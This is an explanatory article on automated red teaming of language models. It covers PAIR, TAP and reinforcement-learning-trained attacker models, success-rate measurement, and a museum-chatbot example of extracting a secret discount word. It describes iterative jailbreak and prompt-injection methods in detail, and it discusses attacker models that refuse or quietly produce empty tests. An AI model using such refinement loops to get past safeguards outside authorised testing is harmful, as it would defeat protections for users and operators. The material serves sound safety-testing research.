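# Using a helper language model to write adversarial test prompts: what it sees, how candidates are tracked, and how people choose among them

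## Testing a language model with another language model

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this means writing prompts that might make a model break its rules and then checking the replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define it as probing a model for harmful outputs, after which the developer updates the model to avoid them. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition that includes any behaviour that violates the developer's goal or policy. They also argue that testers should check a product against its own specific rules before abstract ethical principles.

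People first wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do. Since 2022, developers have also used a second language model, the helper model, to write them. Papers also call it the attacker, the red model or the red-teaming agent.

### Why a trained refusal can fail

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer one anyway. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the model refuses a request but answers the same request when it is worded differently.

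The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives: a chatbot learns to continue text, follow instructions and keep to safety rules, and some prompts bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation: safety training covers a much narrower range of language than initial training, so the model can follow some kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse. Prompts built on these two ideas got past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, on over 96% of the requests tested.

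That result shows that both weaknesses were real, but it is weaker evidence that they account for jailbreaks in general. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated this explanation as a prominent hypothesis about something researchers did not understand well, while *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes the explanation as a starting point. Refusals remain imperfect in current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable, the version on general release. But it reports that Mythos gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

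If a change of wording can undo a refusal, a tester has to try many wordings, which people do slowly. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and collected 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers earned between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation. The narrow range of attacks was perhaps a bigger problem than the money. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects what those 50 thought to try.

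Contests can increase the number of attacks that people write. Dziemian (2026) reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts at prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. But people can have to write many prompts for each success. In another contest, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 1,613 of 110,089 chats, or about one in 68.

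Extensive manual testing also leaves gaps. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Tay as its example of what manual testing overlooks.

### Helper, target and judge

Suppose a museum sells tickets through a chat assistant. The museum's instructions to the assistant contain a discount word for staff and a rule never to reveal it. Before the assistant goes live, the museum wants to know whether a visitor could get the assistant to reveal the word.

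The assistant is the target. The term covers the whole system under test, including any filter the museum has added to block outgoing messages that contain the word. The helper receives a description of the assistant and the goal of the test, which is to make the assistant reveal the word. It then writes a candidate, meaning a prompt that the testers may or may not send. Suppose this candidate is a polite message from a visitor asking for a list of all discounts, including any for staff.

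The testers' software sends the prompt to the assistant, which replies with the student and family prices and adds that staff have a discount word it can't share. A judge then compares the reply with the rule. The judge can be a third language model, a trained classifier or a few lines of code that search for the word. The code would record a failed attempt because the word isn't in the reply. A language model scoring from 0 to 10 might give the reply a 2, because the assistant withheld the word but confirmed that there is one. The better judge depends on what the museum counts as breaking the rule, and judges also make mistakes.

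The candidate, the reply and the score together make one attempt. The helper then usually sees the result and writes another candidate. A series of attempts at one goal against one target is called a run.

Developers use this arrangement on their newest models. For its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had an investigator model probe each model under study in about 3,200 simulated sessions, while a separate judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The sessions drew on about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, so people had made many of the choices about what to test before the sessions began.

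### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out the basic design in February 2022. A helper model, called the red model, generates test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The red model was also Gopher, and the classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots to recognise offensive replies. The method needed no hand-written test questions, but it still relied on human work to define "offensive".

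They generated questions in four ways.

The simplest method was zero-shot generation, in which the helper gets an instruction but no examples. The researchers gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list, collecting half a million different questions. The judge labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. Half a million conversations with crowdworkers would have cost $750,000 at their lowest rate.

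In stochastic few-shot generation, the helper saw five earlier questions as examples before writing a new one. The software picked the examples at random, weighting each question by e^(10r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 therefore had about 22,000 times the weight of one with r = 0. This method drew more offensive replies than the zero-shot method, with similar variety.

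Supervised learning trained the helper on the successful questions instead of including them in its prompt. This produced about the same share of offensive replies as few-shot generation, but the questions were less varied.

The last method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the helper according to how offensive the judge rated the chatbot's reply. A penalty kept the helper's writing close to its original style, and the researchers tried several penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible tended to work. Most of the offensive replies exposed this same weakness. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

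The helper also found problems that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the human-collected dataset. The half million zero-shot questions also exposed a different kind of failure, with 1,709 replies repeating at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data. However, the human adversaries asked openly offensive questions far more often (36% of the time, against at most 19% for any of the helper's methods), so the two approaches tested somewhat different things. Perez and colleagues recommended their method as a complement to manual testing, and warned that a biased helper would leave out some topics and a flawed judge would miss some failures.

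These figures are out of date. Only a hand-written introduction steered the Gopher chatbot towards good behaviour, and ordinary questions were enough to make it misbehave. Models with refusal training are much harder to provoke, and helpers have changed accordingly. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) described a mixed procedure in which experts first probe a model and a language model then produces hundreds or thousands of variations on what they tried. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a helper trained by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In a copy of a prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

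### What the method is not

Jailbreak templates are ready-made texts into which a tester inserts a request. Some, such as the role-play prompt DAN, spread widely on social media in the early days of ChatGPT. A template stays the same whatever the target replies, and a developer who has seen it can train a model against it. Testers may well give a helper model a template as a seed, or starting prompt, but the helper contributes new wording based on it.

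Gradient search uses the target's internal numbers to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a desired reply more likely. It often produces strings of characters that no person would write. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions, since those represent what users might type, and their method needed no access to the target's internals. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) separates methods that alter existing inputs from methods that generate new ones, but adds that techniques from one group can be used in the other.

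In self-criticism, a model looks for faults in its own draft and revises it to produce a better answer. This is easy to confuse with red teaming because the helper and the target in red teaming can be copies of the same model, as they were in 2022. But the red-teaming helper tries to make the target break a rule, and a separate judge decides whether it has.

### Two ways to count success

Most of this research reports an attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed report this rate, which they define as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name misleading. They say that the published figures give the share of attack *goals* that testers reached, and that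 papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

Both rates are valid, but they can differ widely. Suppose the museum has ten rules to test and the helper tries to break each one ten times. If five of the hundred attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal is 50% if those five attempts broke five different rules, but only 10% if they all broke the same one.

The rate per goal rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, an assistant that gives away the discount word in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of giving it away at least once in 50 attempts.

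Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect behind a published comparison from 2023, in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established gradient search scored 31%. The new method had 392 replies per goal to choose from, while the gradient search had one. They also sent 160 unaltered test prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary a lot, and reached 83% of the goals without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge. Evaluators should therefore compare a helper's rate per goal with what plain repetition would have achieved.

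Recent prompt-injection results show the gap in stronger models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for the older Opus 4.5, which should not be ranked against the others because the test conditions may differ. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

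| Target | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

The formula overestimates the rate every time, probably because p varies between scenarios, with attempts often succeeding in some and failing in others however many times the attacker tries. A tester therefore can't safely convert one rate into the other afterwards, and has to keep the result of every attempt to get both.

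OpenAI's report on GPT-Red contains both kinds of rate. The 84% mentioned above is a rate per scenario against GPT-5.1. The report also gives 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is a rate per attempt, for a different type of prompt injection. The newer model is more robust by OpenAI's other measures as well, but dividing one of these rates by the other wouldn't show by how much.

Suppose the museum's run has reached forty attempts. Someone has to decide whether the helper sees all forty, the best five or only the latest when it writes the next candidate. Someone also has to decide what the software records, because if the forty-first candidate works, the museum will want to know which earlier ones it came from and what changed between them. The third decision is whether the candidates to send, develop further or report are chosen by a score or by a person. Most of the differences between current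 methods are in how they handle these three decisions.

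## How a helper model writes and refines candidate prompts

Most methods repeat four steps. The helper proposes one or more candidates, a judge scores the target's replies, a rule selects which candidates to build on, and an update changes what the helper writes next. The few-shot method from 2022 already followed these steps. It selected questions by a weighted draw and used the five chosen questions as its update.

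Methods differ most in how they change what the helper writes. Some prompt a helper with fixed parameters and change only the text it reads from one candidate to the next. Others train the helper, which changes its parameters, so it writes differently even when it reads the same text. Prompted helpers are easier to set up because a tester needs only an existing model and a page of instructions. The two best-known methods of 2023 both use them.

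### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which researchers still use as a standard point of comparison. PAIR sends prompts to the target model and reads the replies, without access to the model's internals.

Before a run starts, the helper receives its instructions. They state the goal of the test, explain the scoring scale, fix the format of the answer and give some examples with reasons why each might work. They also tell the helper that the target will see only the new prompt and nothing of the earlier exchange. The run then goes as follows:

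1. The helper returns a short structured text with two fields. The "improvement" field holds a few sentences on what the last reply showed and what to change, and the "prompt" field holds the new candidate.
2. The software sends the candidate to the target, without the improvement note, and the target replies.
3. The judge scores the candidate and the reply together.
4. If the judge finds a success, the run ends. Otherwise the software adds the candidate, the reply and the score to the helper's history, and the helper writes again.

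In the museum's case, the helper now reads its first attempt, which asked for a list of all discounts and scored 2. It might write in its improvement note that the assistant talks freely about how discounts work, and that the next message could ask what staff do at the checkout. The assistant receives this second message as if it came from a new visitor.

The instructions describe a scale from 1 to 10, but the judge in the main experiments gave only a verdict of success or failure. A reply that nearly succeeded and an outright refusal both counted as failures, so the helper had to tell them apart by reading the replies.

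It isn't clear how much the improvement note helps. PAIR reached 93% of its goals against Vicuna, a small open model, with the note and 87% without it. But what appears to be the same default set-up scored 88% in another of the paper's tests, so the six-point gap could be chance. Removing the examples from the instructions lowered the rate more, to 76%.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 copies of this process in parallel, which they call streams, and stopped each after three steps, so each goal took at most 90 queries to the target. They chose many short streams because successes were most common at the first or second step and returns diminished after that. In streams of more than 50 steps, results got worse as the helper became stuck repeating itself.

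The results below are for 100 test goals, with the open model Mixtral as the helper. The percentages are rates per goal. All the targets are long out of date.

| Target | Goals reached | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

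For comparison, an established gradient search used about 256,000 queries per goal and achieved 56% of goals on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2. PAIR needed far fewer queries, but it was nearly useless against the models with the most thorough safety training at the time.

The query counts somewhat understate how many queries PAIR needs, because they exclude the goals it failed to reach. Against GPT-4, each of the 52 failed goals would have used all 90 queries. Including them raises the average from 23.7 to about 58 queries per goal, which is closer to what a tester should plan for.

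PAIR still works on some recent models. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from another paper in which PAIR succeeded on 72.5% of goals against GPT-5.1, 38.5% against GPT-5.2 and 13% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The same table gives 39% for the much older GPT-4o. These figures shouldn't be used to rank the models, since the older and newer ones probably come from experiments with different helpers and settings.

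PAIR can still be too expensive to use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran it with 8 streams of 12 steps, but abandoned it on one target, Fable 5.1, because of the expense. The other tests of that model covered 7,826 requests each. At up to 96 queries per request, PAIR could have needed about 750,000 queries to cover the same number.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

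Parallel streams also waste effort. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Attacks* that many of PAIR's first candidates followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same history. Most of the candidates had also drifted from the goal. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), adds branching to reduce repetition and prunes candidates that have drifted.

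In each round, the helper rewrites every prompt it is working on in several ways. An evaluator model removes the rewrites that no longer fit the goal. The software sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the run. Otherwise, the software keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round and deletes the others. Each surviving branch has its own history, so the helper can try different strategies on different branches.

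*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this process using S_t, the set of prompts kept after round t. The helper writes b rewrites of each prompt in S_t, a filter removes the off-topic ones, and the W highest-scoring prompts that remain form S_(t+1). PAIR is the special case in which b is 1 and nothing is pruned.

Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor to 4, the width W to 10 and the depth to 10 rounds. Suppose the museum used these settings. The helper would start with four rewrites. If one asked about opening hours, the evaluator would remove it and the software would send the other three. If none of those succeeded, the software would keep all three, since the width allows ten, and the helper would write twelve rewrites in the second round. From the third round on, the helper could write at most 40 per round. These settings allow up to 340 queries over ten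 rounds, which is within the paper's simpler upper limit of 400.

In practice most runs ended much sooner. The figures below are for 50 goals, with Vicuna as the helper and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The query counts include failed goals, so they can't be compared directly with the ones Chao and colleagues published.

| Target | PAIR: goals reached | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: goals reached | TAP: mean queries |
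|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

On the GPT models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries. The result for Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret because TAP could make several times as many queries per goal, and some of its lead on a difficult target may come from that larger allowance. PAIR's limit was apparently 60 queries per goal, since it averaged exactly 60 against Llama 2, where it never succeeded.

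The researchers also removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the process 40 times per goal to make up for the smaller number of queries. Without the filter for off-topic prompts, the rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can push useful ones out of the ten places, and a helper that has just written an off-topic prompt is more likely to write another.

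TAP's advantage depends partly on the evaluator. GPT-4 wrongly counted 13% of unsuccessful replies as successes. When the researchers labelled the replies by hand, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo was 18%, compared with 40 percentage points when GPT-4 labelled them.

### Training the helper

A prompted helper starts each run with the same tendencies. Training can make it better at the task, but training that rewards only success tends to make it repeat one kind of prompt. Suppose one phrasing gets the museum's assistant to reveal the word nine times in ten. Finding a second weakness brings no extra reward, and almost any other phrasing will score lower on average, so training makes the successful phrasing more common until the helper writes little else. This happened in 2022, when most of the strongest helper's questions came to include the word "invisible".

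At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing goals separately from writing prompts (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A language model first produces a long and varied list of goals, either from a few examples or by converting an existing dataset of human-written attacks. These goals don't have to work as prompts, so this step can focus on variety.

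Each goal comes with a criterion for success. In one of the paper's harmless examples, the goal is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the reply "urges daily exercise". The software turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question for a grading model and uses the probability the grader gives to "yes" as a reward. For the museum, the question would be whether the reply contains the staff discount word.

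The helper then makes a series of attempts at the same goal, five during training, and sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. Its reward for each attempt is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success is the grader's probability. In the tests for unsafe content, the researchers averaged it with the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. R_example applies only to the first attempt and measures how close that attempt is in meaning to an example prompt for the same goal. Because the examples are varied, this makes the helper's prompts differ more from goal to goal.

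R_diversity applies to the later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity between the new prompt and the most similar earlier one. The software measures similarity between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the full method, it first removes the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so the rest mostly reflects style and tactics. R_length penalises long prompts, because the helper had made prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text. R_length never falls below 0.5, because the researchers considered it less important.

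Because the two terms are multiplied, the helper can't make up for repetition with more success. A prompt that always succeeds (1.0) but nearly repeats an earlier one (0.05) scores 0.05, while one that succeeds half the time (0.5) and is fairly new (0.6) scores 0.30. Adding the terms would give the two prompts almost the same score, 1.05 and 1.10.

The researchers trained helpers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and tested them on 654 new goals, with ten attempts each. The success rate is the share of attempts that the moderation classifier flagged. A higher variety score means the prompts are less similar to each other.

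| Method | Success | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning almost always succeeded, and almost always in the same way. The full method succeeded less often but used much more varied tactics. A success rate per goal, counting only the best of the ten attempts, would have hidden this difference, because both plain reinforcement learning and the new multi-step training reached 100%.

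The 79% figure, however, counts any reply that the moderation classifier flagged, whether or not the reply did what the goal asked for. Judged by the criteria for the individual goals, the multi-step methods succeeded in only 3% of attempts. The helper had mostly learned to produce replies that the classifier would flag, regardless of the goal it was given. Results were more convincing for prompt injection, where the criterion was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded in 35% of those attempts, against 2% for prompting, and its prompts were nearly as varied as those from prompting.

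Training was also unreliable. The researchers trained each helper three times, and the results varied widely between runs and were sensitive to small choices in the reward. The curiosity method's success rate, for example, was 69% plus or minus 42 points. OpenAI has continued this line of work with GPT-Red, which it has also compared with a prompted GPT-5.5.

### Query cost, transfer and variety

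Trained helpers can work with very few attempts. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a helper trained alongside a defending model wrote ten prompts per goal, with no feedback between them. It achieved about 56% of goals against the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the second-best result in a comparison that included PAIR and TAP.

But the count of ten queries excludes those used to train the helper. To collect training data for *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 candidates for each category of rule and got five replies from the target to each candidate. That comes to 900,000 replies for the nine categories they trained on. This is practical when the target is a small model on the tester's own computers, as theirs was, but probably not when it is a commercial system that charges for every reply. Training is therefore worthwhile mainly for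 testers who will use the helper many times.

Prompted helpers may not need so many rounds of refinement either. Hu and colleagues compared PAIR with a simpler approach in which the helper writes many candidates independently. This approach tests the candidates on small open models first, then tries only the most successful ones on the target. With the same helper and number of helper calls, it achieved 92% of goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28% for PAIR.

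That fits with PAIR's tendency to succeed in the first step or two. However, the comparison limited only the number of calls to the helper, and the simpler approach also used many replies from the stand-in models, which PAIR didn't have. The result shows that generating many candidates and screening them on stand-in models can beat refinement, but it doesn't show that feedback from the target is worthless.

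Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, further reduced the number of target queries needed for screening. They sent a small batch of candidates to six open models, counted how many gave an unsafe reply to each, and trained another model to predict that count. The trained model could then screen new candidates without querying any target.

Screening of this kind only works if prompts transfer, meaning that prompts that succeed on one model also succeed on another. They often do. Of the prompts PAIR had found for GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% worked on Claude Instant and none on Claude 2.1. Hu and colleagues found transfer rates between 61% and 89% among five open models. Their approach did much worse on GPT-5, reaching 23% of goals at the low reasoning setting and none at the medium setting, where the system rejected most of the prompts with an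 error message. They suspected that the system had filters around the model, which a test on stand-ins alone would have missed.

The helper itself also has to work against new targets. A prompted helper can start on a new target at once and adapt to its replies, while a trained helper is tied more closely to the target it learned from. Yuan and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing which target to train against. A helper trained against a strong target succeeds so rarely that it has little to learn from, while one trained against a weak target tends to learn tricks that fail on stronger ones.

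The evidence from *Jailbreak-Zero* is more encouraging. Training on nine categories of rule made the helper two to four times as successful on categories it hadn't trained on, although using more than about 3,000 examples per category made these results worse. The trained helper also remained effective when the researchers repeatedly trained the target to refuse the prompts it had found. Over two rounds, its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, while a prompted helper's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. The trained helper had an advantage because the researchers retrained it after each round.

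A trained helper can beat a prompted one on both success rate and variety, depending on its training data. The usual view is that prompted helpers write more varied prompts and trained helpers more successful ones, and Beutel and colleagues' table supports this. When Hu and colleagues trained their helper on a plain sample of successful prompts, its average success rate rose from the prompted version's 21.1% to 56.2%, but the number of distinct topics in its successful prompts fell from about 196 to 182. They then removed near-duplicates from the training data and added examples that resembled real users' messages. The resulting helper succeeded 48.4% of the time and covered 321 topics.

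Prompted helpers can also write more varied prompts if the variety comes from outside the helper. Diao and colleagues gave theirs a different persona for each prompt, with an occupation and background, instead of a seed. For the museum, the personas might include a teacher planning a school trip and a retired guide. On a measure of how much the prompts differ from one another, Diao and colleagues' harder dataset scored 0.83, while five older methods that start from seeds scored 0.29 to 0.67.

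All these scores depend on how a researcher defines variety. Beutel and colleagues noted that prompts from the curiosity method scored fairly well but looked very similar to a human reader. Someone should therefore read a sample of the prompts before trusting a score.

### When the helper declines

The choice of helper can matter as much as the method. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three helpers. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by their figures. They suggested that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training made it less likely to write attacks and because it was harder to make it follow the required format.

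The difference is larger with more robust targets. In Hu and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, the strongest helper achieved 99.5% of goals and the weakest 82%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same two helpers achieved 96% and 30.5%. Replacing the helpers' instructions with PAIR's barely changed these figures. A tester who used only the weaker helper might have concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fairly safe.

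Well-aligned models often decline to act as helpers. A model asked for an adversarial prompt usually can't check whether the person has permission to run the test, so declining may be reasonable, but it leaves an authorised test incomplete. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 declined about 85% of such requests. Even the helper that the researchers then trained for the job sometimes refused. Refusal rates vary between model families. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a small Llama 3.1 model declined about 25% of the time in the helper's role, while the researchers saw no refusals from Qwen models.

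*ATTCK-R* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a helper. Sometimes the model refused outright, which was easy to notice because the software couldn't process the refusal and the run stopped. At other times it returned correctly formatted text that contained no real test, and the run continued, sometimes for many turns, without a serious attempt.

The second failure is worse for a tester because it looks like success. Suppose the museum has ten rules, and for three of them the helper writes only polite questions that don't test the rule. The assistant answers them correctly and the judge records thirty failed attempts, so the museum gets a perfect score on three untested rules.

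Refusals by the helper also lower the measured success rate. If a quarter of the candidates for each goal contain no real test, an 8% success rate per attempt will appear as 6%. Refusals are unlikely to be spread that evenly, because a helper will presumably decline most often when a goal sounds most harmful, and those may be the goals a developer most needs to test.

TAP's filter for off-topic prompts would catch many of the empty candidates, and the software can record them as declined instead of failed. The results should then list any goal without a real attempt as untested. The museum could ask an employee to write prompts for those three rules by hand.

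Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing a helper that rarely refuses, but this limits their options. The *ATTCK-R* experiments ended up with helpers from a single model family, Qwen 3. Diao and colleagues warn that suitable helpers may become scarcer as safety training improves. If the remaining ones are older or less capable, researchers will see fewer refusals, but the weak helpers will make targets look safer than they are. Developers have more options than outside evaluators. OpenAI, for instance, was able to train its 2024 helper from an internal model that had never learned to refuse.

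## How much history the helper sees within one run

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time the helper writes a candidate, the software has to send it the instructions again, along with any earlier attempts it should see. Developers measure this text in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes and a provider charges for. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

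The context budget is a limit on how many tokens of instructions and history the helper reads before it writes the next candidate, plus a rule for choosing which history to include. Suppose the museum's helper has 1,500 tokens of instructions and each past attempt takes up 800. A limit of 4,700 tokens leaves room for four attempts. The museum could include the latest four, the four with the highest scores or four picked at random, and the helper would probably write different candidates in each case. The limit can't exceed the helper's context window, the most text it can read at once, but testers often set the limit far lower.

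### What the helper is allowed to know

The budget limits how much the helper reads. Access is decided separately and determines what kinds of information it may read, such as the target's instructions, the judge's scores or the private reasoning that many current models write before they reply.

Changing what the helper can see makes it a test of a different attacker. Changing the budget doesn't do this, though it can make the test cheaper or more effective. For example, a visitor using a museum's assistant sees only its replies, while a former employee may have read its instructions. In *SecPO*, a method for training models to resist prompt injection, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows the user's request, the harmless data around the injected text and the format in which the model receives them. They acknowledge that this favours the attacker, since a real one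 might not know all of it. But their attacks on agents in the AgentDojo benchmark didn't use the target's private reasoning.

More access can also spoil a test. If the museum gives the helper the assistant's full instructions, the helper may copy the discount word into a candidate. A judge that searches the reply for the word would record a success even if the assistant had only repeated it from the candidate. The museum should blank out the word in the helper's copy.

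### Whether the target remembers too

Refinement history is the set of earlier attempts that the helper sees but the target does not remember, as in PAIR. Conversation history is the set of earlier turns that both models see. With conversation history, a target that has just refused to give the staff word sees its refusal along with the next message, and may well stick to it. But the conversation can also build on earlier turns, as real users' conversations do.

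Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues tried both kinds in *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024). They took 100 harmful questions as goals and used the same model as helper and target. In the refinement version, the helper saw the target's earlier replies but no scores, whereas PAIR gives its helper both. A judge rated each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table gives the highest rating per goal, averaged over the goals. All four models are long out of date.

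| Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself, one attempt | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Refinement history, five attempts | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 2.54 |
| Conversation that opens with the question, five turns | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Conversation with a free opening, five turns | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |

Kour and colleagues take the difference between the first two rows as evidence that a helper learns from earlier replies. But the helper had five attempts and the plain question was tried only once, so five attempts without any history would have been a fairer comparison.

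The second and third rows are easier to compare. Both methods open with the same question and send five messages, so the main difference is whether the target can see the earlier turns. Refinement history scored higher on all four models. When the helper could choose its own opening, the conversation did better than refinement on two models and worse on the other two. An early refusal therefore seems to hurt later attempts when the target can still see it.

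### What showing everything costs

At step k of a run, a helper with full history reads s tokens of fixed instructions and k − 1 earlier attempts of a tokens each. Over K steps, the input adds up to

Ks + aK(K − 1)/2

because 0 + 1 + … + (K − 1) equals K(K − 1)/2. The cost of the instructions grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the cost of the history grows roughly with its square. A run twice as long needs about four times as many tokens of history.

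Suppose the museum allows 90 attempts, the most that PAIR normally makes per goal. With s = 1,500 and a = 800, a stream of three steps uses 4,500 tokens for instructions and 2,400 for history, so the thirty streams needed for 90 attempts use 207,000 tokens. A single stream of 90 steps uses 135,000 tokens for instructions and 3,204,000 for history, or about 3.34 million in total, which is 16 times as much.

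The average input per attempt is s + a(L − 1)/2, where L is the number of steps in a stream. With the museum's figures, the history takes up more of the input than the instructions do in streams of five or more steps.

Showing the helper only the latest w attempts stops this growth. The total is then Ks + a(wK − w(w + 1)/2) if K is at least w. With w = 4, the 90-step stream uses 135,000 tokens for instructions and 280,000 for history. The total is 415,000 tokens, 88% less than with full history.

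Prompt caching makes this saving much smaller. The provider stores the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt, then charges less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Full history caches well because each prompt is the previous one plus one new attempt. With a sliding window, dropping the oldest attempt changes the text right after the instructions, so the model has to process all four attempts again.

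The last column gives the cost in equivalent full-price tokens, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, storing them is free, and the 30 short streams share one stored copy of the instructions.

| Design for 90 attempts | Tokens the helper reads | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 30 streams of 3, full history | 207,000 | 65,000 |
| One stream of 90, latest four attempts | 415,000 | 291,000 |
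| One stream of 90, full history | 3,339,000 | 399,000 |

With caching, the window saves only 27%. But caching reduces the bill without shortening what the helper reads, which still reaches 72,700 tokens at the last step of the long stream.

Conversation history takes additional compute because the target also has to reread the whole conversation at every turn, whereas with refinement history the target reads only the new candidate.

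### What published methods show the helper

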